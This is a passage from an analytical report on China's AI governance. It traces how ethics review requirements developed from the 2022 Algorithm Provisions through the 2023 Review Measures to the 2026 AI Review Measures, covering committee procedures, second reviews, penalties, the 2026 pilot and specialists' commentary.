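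The draft also gave users control over the tags that a service attaches to them. Toner pointed out that explicit tags play only a small part in what Douyin recommends, which also depends on which videos people watch and for how long. TikTok already let users download their data, but they got a spreadsheet with thousands of rows. Explaining an algorithm's decisions would also be hard, because the technical methods were immature. Toner thought users would most likely be left with the option to switch off personalisation, which few would want to do. The final text still lets users choose or delete tags, but drops the option to revise them.

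These doubts are about the same kind of vagueness found in the ethics review requirement. Toner did not conclude that the rules would fail, and thought other governments might copy the parts that worked.

Triolo read the draft as regulators "signalling" to the industry that they would examine every corner of the digital economy for unpopular or harmful practices. One target was charging loyal customers, or owners of expensive phones, more for the same product. Alibaba, Tencent and other platforms had grown for years with little regulation, and Xi Jinping had begun to indicate that technology companies could not focus only on profit. The draft backed this message with duties and fines.

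Some of the changes between the draft and the final text weakened the Provisions. Webster's summary notes that the final text no longer bars "discriminatory or biased user tags". Under the draft, a provider that used such tags could have faced a fine. The CAC and its partners removed this ban within months of the Ethical Norms, which call on developers to avoid bias and discrimination. Webster gives no reason for the removal. The final text also only encourages providers to make ranking and recommendation more transparent, which the draft required, and it drops the fine for failing to do so. An ethics review under Article 7 might well cover bias or transparency, but the article doesn't require it to.

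Later enforcement supports Triolo's reading more than it helps answer Toner's questions. In November 2024 the four bodies that had issued the Provisions announced a campaign against common problems with platform algorithms. According to TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024), the targets included repetitive recommendations, manipulated trending lists, harm to delivery workers and higher prices for regular customers. The Provisions had covered most of these subjects since 2022, so the rules alone had evidently not ended the practices.

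It is hard to tell how often Article 7 has led to a penalty. The CAC usually leaves punishment to its local offices, and DigiChina's analysis of the CAC's enforcement powers found that it had not yet published full decisions. MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that in 2025 local offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators. These totals also cover online content, data security and personal information, and do not show whether any company was fined for lacking an ethics review system.

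## 2022 to 2026: ethics review becomes a procedure

From March 2022, companies covered by Article 7 of the Algorithm Provisions needed an ethics review system, but no official text explained how to run one. In their Opinions on science and technology ethics, issued that month, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council told organisations doing sensitive research in AI, the life sciences and medicine to set up ethics committees. MOST and nine other bodies turned this instruction into a procedure in the 2023 Review Measures.

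In CSET's translation, the Measures cover research and technology development that involves people, their personal data or laboratory animals. They also cover work that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. An AI project can therefore be covered because it uses personal data or may pose one of these risks.

### Committees and the second review

An organisation working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the Measures do not define. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. An organisation without a suitable committee must commission another organisation's committee, in writing, to do the review.

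A committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the relevant technology, specialists in subjects such as ethics and law, people of different genders and people from outside the organisation. The organisation pays for the committee and must ensure that it works independently. The chair can leave the review of low-risk projects and minor changes to two members, but if they give a negative opinion or disagree, the project goes to a full meeting.

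Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, which CSET translates as "expert reconsideration". An appendix lists seven kinds of project, and three of them concern AI or closely related systems:

- systems combining humans and computers that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness
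- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk

### One company's route through the procedure

Suppose a company is developing an algorithm that will choose which political news millions of people see. The project head first assesses the ethical risks, using a method the company's committee has drawn up. Since the algorithm could affect public order, the project head must apply for a review. The application describes the project, its funding and data sources, possible risks, and plans for preventing them or responding to an emergency. It also includes a written promise to comply with ethics requirements.

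The committee generally has 30 days to decide after accepting the application. At least five members must attend, and two-thirds of those present must agree. Members check whether the company handles data lawfully, whether the algorithm is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and whether users' interests are protected. The committee can approve the project, require changes or reject it with reasons. Appeals go to the same committee.

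Even with the committee's approval, the company can't start, because its algorithm is on the list for a second review. The company applies to the responsible provincial department or the ministry in charge of its industry, which convenes a panel of at least five experts in the field, along with specialists in subjects such as ethics and law. Members of the company's own committee may not take part. The panel considers whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, taking China's technological development into account. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree, and the authority generally replies within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. Together, the two reviews could take about two months.

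After approval, the company has 30 days to register the project on a national platform that MOST is responsible for building. It must also have registered the committee, and it reports on both by 31 March each year. In most cases, the committee reviews the project again at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for projects not on the list. It can suspend or stop the work if the risks change.

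The procedure is detailed, but the entry that brings this company into the second review is vague. The appendix sets no minimum number of users and does not explain how to measure an ability to mobilise opinion. This company is an easy case, but a developer of a shopping app with a comments section would find it much harder to tell whether the entry applied.

Article 34 also exempts a listed project from review by outside experts if it already needs another official approval that requires compliance with ethics. The company's own committee still has to review the project.

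### Where a fine could come from

The 2023 Review Measures are a normative document, so they cannot create fines. Article 47 lists the breaches, which include forging an approval, starting work without one and going beyond what the committee approved. It leaves the penalty to "laws, administrative regulations, and relevant provisions" without naming any.

The most likely source of penalties is the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which the Measures cite as a basis. When research violates ethics, that law allows authorities to order corrections, recover public funding and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases, they can also bar offenders from publicly funded projects for a period. The law does not specify the amount of a fine. A company could also argue that skipping a review does not in itself make research unethical, and a private company without state grants would have little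 public funding to lose.

If the company in the example runs an online recommendation service, its more direct risk is the fine in the Algorithm Provisions for lacking an ethics review system. An authority could use the 2023 Review Measures to judge whether the company's review system was adequate, although neither text requires this.

The Measures also make organisations primarily responsible for investigating their own violations. If the organisation itself is the suspect, the authority above it investigates. If there is no such authority, as would usually be the case for a private company, the provincial science department organises the investigation.

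### DigiChina's contributors in 2023

DigiChina held two forums on AI rules in 2023, both before MOST published the final Measures on 8 October. Some of the comments raise questions that also apply to ethics review, although neither forum was about it.

The first, DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, discussed the CAC's April 2023 draft on services that generate text, images and other content. Toner wondered why the draft claimed to cover research and development when its other articles applied only to providers of products and services. The final rules excluded development work that a company has not offered to the public. The 2023 Review Measures cover this earlier stage, so a company may need an ethics review long before it has a product for the CAC to regulate.

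Triolo doubted that regulators had the capacity to monitor and evaluate algorithms, and thought it unclear whether the CAC's experience with content control would be enough. He expected the rules to work at first mainly as a deterrent. The 2023 Review Measures require less of officials because companies' own committees do most of the checking, but this makes the checking somewhat less independent.

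The second forum, on 23 August, discussed an unofficial draft AI law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Its central idea was a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a government permit. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, who had co-edited the English translation, called the draft "hazy" on which AI capabilities counted as high-risk. Zhou also pointed out that it did not explain how the negative list would relate to MOST's ethics reviews.

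The appendix to the final Measures partly settled the first point by listing the AI projects that MOST and its partners considered risky enough for a second review. It could not settle the second, because a project might appear on one list and not the other. The scholars' draft did connect ethics review to permits in a more basic way. Article 40, in the translation DigiChina hosts, requires companies to carry out ethics reviews under existing national rules, and a company without a review system could not get a permit.

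The draft would also have attached much larger fines to ethics review. A company that breached Article 40 and refused to correct the breach could have been fined up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the maximum was 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. For any large platform, even the lower of those two amounts would be far above the 100,000 yuan in the Algorithm Provisions.

Mingli Shi argued that the new AI office proposed in the draft would need explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and that existing agencies' powers would need limits. Otherwise, Shi argued, several regulators would continue to compete over the same subject, as they had in privacy. Shi also warned that a long, broad or vague negative list could confuse companies and hold back the technology. The same objection applies to the list in the 2023 Review Measures.

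A higher-ranking text might not solve the problem. The Personal Information Protection Law already had provisions on automated decisions that harm individuals, but Hunter Dorwart, of the law firm Bird & Bird, knew of no case where anyone had enforced them.

### From Xi's signal to new Measures

In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI and called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical guidelines. The specialists in DigiChina's forum the next month disagreed about what would follow. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the directives signalled "imminent regulatory action". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou noted that the Ethical Norms of 2021 had already referred to mechanisms like the risk warnings Xi requested. They thought it unclear whether his directives would speed up implementation, because standards bodies already had detailed work plans.

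According to CSET, MIIT published draft measures on AI ethics on 7 August 2025, about three months after the forum. The timing fits Singer's prediction, but MIIT may already have been preparing the draft before Xi's speech, so the speech may not have caused it.

MIIT and nine other bodies announced the final 2026 AI Review Measures on 3 April 2026, and the measures took effect when issued. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, dates their adoption to 20 March. CSET's May 2026 translation is of the August draft, so the comparison below uses the unofficial translation of the final text in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

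| Subject | 2023 Review Measures | 2026 AI Review Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lead ministry | MOST | MOST coordinates science ethics as a whole; MIIT leads on AI |
| Organisation without a suitable committee | Commissions another committee | Commissions an ethics service centre |
| AI projects needing a second review | Three kinds, on a list of seven | The same three, in slightly different words |
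| Who conducts the second review | Panel convened by a province or ministry | The same, though officials may give the work to a service centre |
| Appeals | No deadlines | Three working days to appeal, seven for a new decision |
| Exemption from the second review | Official approvals that already cover ethics | Also covers registration and filing under rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI |
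| Penalties | No law named | Four laws named |

The service centres are the main addition. The 2023 text said only that the state should explore setting up review centres. Under the new Measures, local authorities and ministries may create them to provide reviews, training and advice, and each centre must have full-time qualified staff. This could help small companies that can't find seven suitable committee members. A company can commission a centre to conduct the first review of a project, but the same centre may not also conduct the second. The Measures put the centres under official supervision but set no rules on fees, so it is hard to predict how often a centre would reject a paying client's project.

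The new Measures are also more specific about what reviewers must examine. Reviewers have to consider how developers chose the training data, whether users can intervene in a system's basic operation and whether logs make each stage traceable. The 2019 Governance Principles called only for systems to "gradually achieve auditability". Developers now know to keep logs, but the Measures don't specify how much information is "sufficient".

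Under the wider exemption, the company in the earlier example may no longer need the outside experts if it has to file its recommendation algorithm with the CAC and ethics is part of what the CAC checks. Many of the algorithms that can influence public opinion could avoid the second review this way, but how many do will depend on whether officials treat the existing filing rules as covering ethics.

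For penalties, Article 32 refers to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. The first three laws allow large fines, but only for conduct that breaches them. A company that protects its data properly but skips the ethics review would probably face penalties mainly under the fourth.

The Measures appear to have the same rank as the 2023 text. GMT8 Press reproduces the covering document, which is a numbered notice from MIIT and its partners to provincial departments, not the signed order that a ministry rule needs. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the text a "trial guideline", which makes it sound more optional than it is.

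Geopolitechs' introduction, by contrast, overstates what companies must do. It says that every company developing AI must set up a committee, and that companies must submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the articles it translates require neither. Article 9 refers back to the 2023 rule, which makes a committee compulsory only for research in sensitive areas.

### The pilot and other signs of implementation

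MIIT started testing the ethics review system soon after the Measures appeared. In *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a pilot from 1 June to 30 November 2026. Each participating province was to nominate one or two cities. The pilot began in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

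The cities were to help set up committees and service centres, review real projects and turn what they learned into technical standards. MIIT also wanted a database of ethics risk cases. Provincial authorities had to arrange at least three second reviews during the six months. This low target suggests that many provinces had little experience of such reviews, even though the requirement had been in force since December 2023. MIIT offered successful regions publicity, favourable policies and funding.

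In August, MIIT said at a press conference that several cities were carrying out ethics reviews and providing related services, according to Beijing News's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). The report does not give the number of reviews or their results. None of these accounts of the pilot mentions a penalty for breaking either set of Measures.

Companies are also responding by setting up new committees, though it is hard to judge how much these do, as with Megvii's earlier one. *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, reports that the social networking company Soul App set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June.

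MIIT has also used ethics to address foreign governments. On 17 July it helped release an international action plan on AI ethics at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan, described in Xinhua's *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* (2026), is largely signalling and calls on countries to act according to their own circumstances.

Xi gave the keynote speech at the same conference, and DigiChina asked five specialists about the event. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought the speech showed that the government was paying much more attention to AI regulation and ethics. She expected stricter rules on what companies can release and more testing beforehand. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group also saw a shift in rhetoric, but was unsure whether action would follow. She called China's current requirements for foundation models, the large models that other products are built on, "modest". Samm Sacks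 of New America said that officials at the conference signalled broad ambitions for companies to interpret, and that companies might benefit from aligning with them.

None of the five mentioned the 2026 AI Review Measures, which had been in force for more than three months.

Some Chinese specialists also think the principles have not been put into practice enough. In late November 2026, scholars and officials founded the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics at Fudan University in Shanghai. Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026) reports that Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the society's first conference that the field has enough consensus but too little action. Jiang argued that ethical principles are hard to apply because they lack concrete measures of compliance. The society plans to help write such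 standards.
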